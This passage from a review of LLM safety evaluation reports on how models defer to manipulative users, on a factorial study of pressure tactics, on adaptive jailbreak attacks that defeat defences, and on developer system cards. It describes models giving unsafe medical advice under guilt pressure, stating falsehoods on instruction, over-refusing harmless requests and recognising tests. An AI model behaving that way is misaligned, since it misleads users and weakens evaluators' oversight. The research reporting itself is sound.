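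Researchers still use both measures, for example in *No Matter Who You Are* (2026). But *FIGS* (2026) points out that SYCON-Bench never gives the model a valid reason to change its position, so a model that rejected every correction would get a perfect score. DuET-PD avoids this problem by measuring wrongful flips and accepted corrections separately.

### Consecutive unsafe turns

In some conversations, how long a lapse lasts matters more than when it starts. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini in 14 scripted ten-turn conversations, with five runs of each. In one conversation, a manipulative user uses guilt and emotional pressure to try to get unsafe medical advice. A judge model scored the safety of the advice in each reply from 1 to 10.

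The three models were less safe with the manipulative user than their averages over all 14 conversations suggest. Those averages were between 9.28 and 9.70, high enough to suggest that the models were almost always safe. With the manipulative user, GPT-4o averaged 7.58, GPT-5-mini 6.46 and o4-mini 5.84, and scores on some turns were much lower. All three models' scores dropped sharply at the second turn. GPT-4o then alternated between lapses and recoveries, while o4-mini stayed between 3.0 and 4.0 for several turns and recovered only when the pressure eased. GPT-5-mini fell about as far as o4-mini but recovered sooner.

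Keeman and Keeman propose measuring the "trough duration", the number of consecutive turns in which a model gives unsafe advice before it recovers. A model that gives unsafe advice at turns 2, 5 and 8 could have the same average score as one that gives it at turns 4, 5 and 6, but their trough durations are 1 and 3. The second model is probably more dangerous, because the user gets no safe reply between the unsafe ones that might make them doubt the advice.

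The paper gives inconsistent lengths for o4-mini's trough. In the text it is described as five consecutive turns, but the turns listed are 4 to 7, which is four, and a figure caption gives seven turns at or below the danger threshold of 5. The curve may also average the five runs, as another curve in the paper does, so possibly no single conversation had a trough that long. The judge is a product of the first author's company, and nobody had yet validated its scores against human experts. Despite these problems, the case for looking at individual turns is strong, but the ranking of the three models is less certain.

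### Separating the tactics

Manipulative messages often combine several tactics, so an overall score can't show which of them worked. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (An, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a factorial design, which tests every combination of tactics and instructions. The user either did or didn't order the model to obey, belittle it, make approval depend on the answer, and insist that it accept the user's version of reality. The study also varied whether the standing instructions put truth or the user's satisfaction first. It tested six models on about 30,000 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese, with 32 versions of each question.

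To measure deference, a judge model decided whether each reply accepted a wrong answer suggested by the user. A logistic regression then estimated a coefficient β for each tactic, coded as −1 when absent and +1 when present. Adding a tactic raises its code by 2, so it multiplies the odds of accepting the wrong answer by e^(2β). The table gives these multipliers, calculated from the published coefficients and averaged over the two kinds of standing instructions. A dash marks an effect that was not statistically significant.

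| Model | Orders | Belittling | Conditional approval | Denying reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 6.9 | 109 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.55 | – | 0.62 | – |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.58 | – | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.8 | – | – | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.8 | – | – | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.6 | – | – | 4.9 |

Orders made four of the models more likely to accept the wrong answer and the other two less likely. A score averaged over models or tactics would hide this difference. GPT-5, a closed model, has the largest multiplier for every tactic, although An and colleagues write in their introduction that open models are more vulnerable than closed ones.

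Standing instructions to put the user's satisfaction first made all six models less accurate and more deferential, though the increase in deference was not significant in Qwen3-Max.

GPT-5's multiplier of 109 applies to odds, not rates. It would raise a rate of 0.1% to about 10%, or a rate of 1% to about 52%. Denying reality also includes an instruction to answer as if the user were right. A model that complies may just be following that instruction, as it would when asked to write fiction, and the score can't distinguish this from being misled.

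### Attacks fitted to the defence

A model can pass every test its developer thought of and still fail against someone who studies it. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) showed this with an artificial rule that the model must never write the word "purple". Checking replies for the word was trivial, so any failure had to come from the training.

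They used DPO to train three models of about 7 billion parameters to follow the rule. All three avoided the word 100% of the time on ordinary questions that invited it, but at most 3.5% of the time when a search program fitted an attack to each trained model. The team then retrained the models with such attacks added to the training data. The retrained models avoided the word 100% of the time under new attacks fitted to their earlier versions, but at most 8.7% of the time under attacks fitted to the retrained models.

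These attacks were technical exploits that needed access to the models' parameters, so the figures don't measure how the models would respond to a manipulative person. Fixed attacks can also make defences look stronger than they are. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each. The attack success rate was above 90% for most of the defences, although the original evaluations had reported rates near zero for the majority.

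### What developers report

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the documents released with a model. The cards compare released models that differ in many ways, so they can't show what SFT or preference optimisation contributed. They are still useful for seeing how developers test models much larger than those in most controlled studies.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests of resistance to users seeking harmful help. The first uses a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker that was not used to produce training data. Astra refused more often than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but some of its lead is probably due to the prompts having been written against earlier models.

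In the second test, attackers adapt to the model's replies over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts, so the pass rate is the counterpart of ASR@N. Astra again did better than earlier models. This result is stronger evidence because the attackers were quite different from those used in training. Both tests leave out the safeguards in OpenAI's products, which make harmful help harder to obtain.

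OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental caveats, and that it handles harmful requests more safely. The company warns that finding no failures in its wider alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings, partly because models can sometimes recognise a test.

Anthropic's results are more mixed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports resistance mostly for Mythos. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics and did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, but it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It was also slightly more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify, which users could exploit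 by lying. Safety instructions on Anthropic's website improved its handling of harmful requests in single-turn and multi-turn tests.

Mythos 5.1 was less honest than recent Claude models under standing instructions to state something false. It complied more often when it judged that the falsehood would do little harm. Because the pressure came from standing instructions, the result doesn't show how the model responds to a user who insists on a wrong answer.

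Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model and behaves similarly to Opus 4.8 in multi-turn conversations. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also had very low over-refusal rates in Anthropic's tests, but their replies to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects. Changes to the website's standing instructions largely fixed this. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a reservation about "wet blanket" responses. Sonnet 5 also refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it refused more harmless ones too.

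Outside critics question how informative such tests still are. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objects that Anthropic's evaluations are increasingly automated and have become saturated, meaning that the model passes nearly all of them. OpenAI also describes saturation in its own work. Its older tests no longer distinguished one model from the next, so it now uses difficult conversations based on real use.
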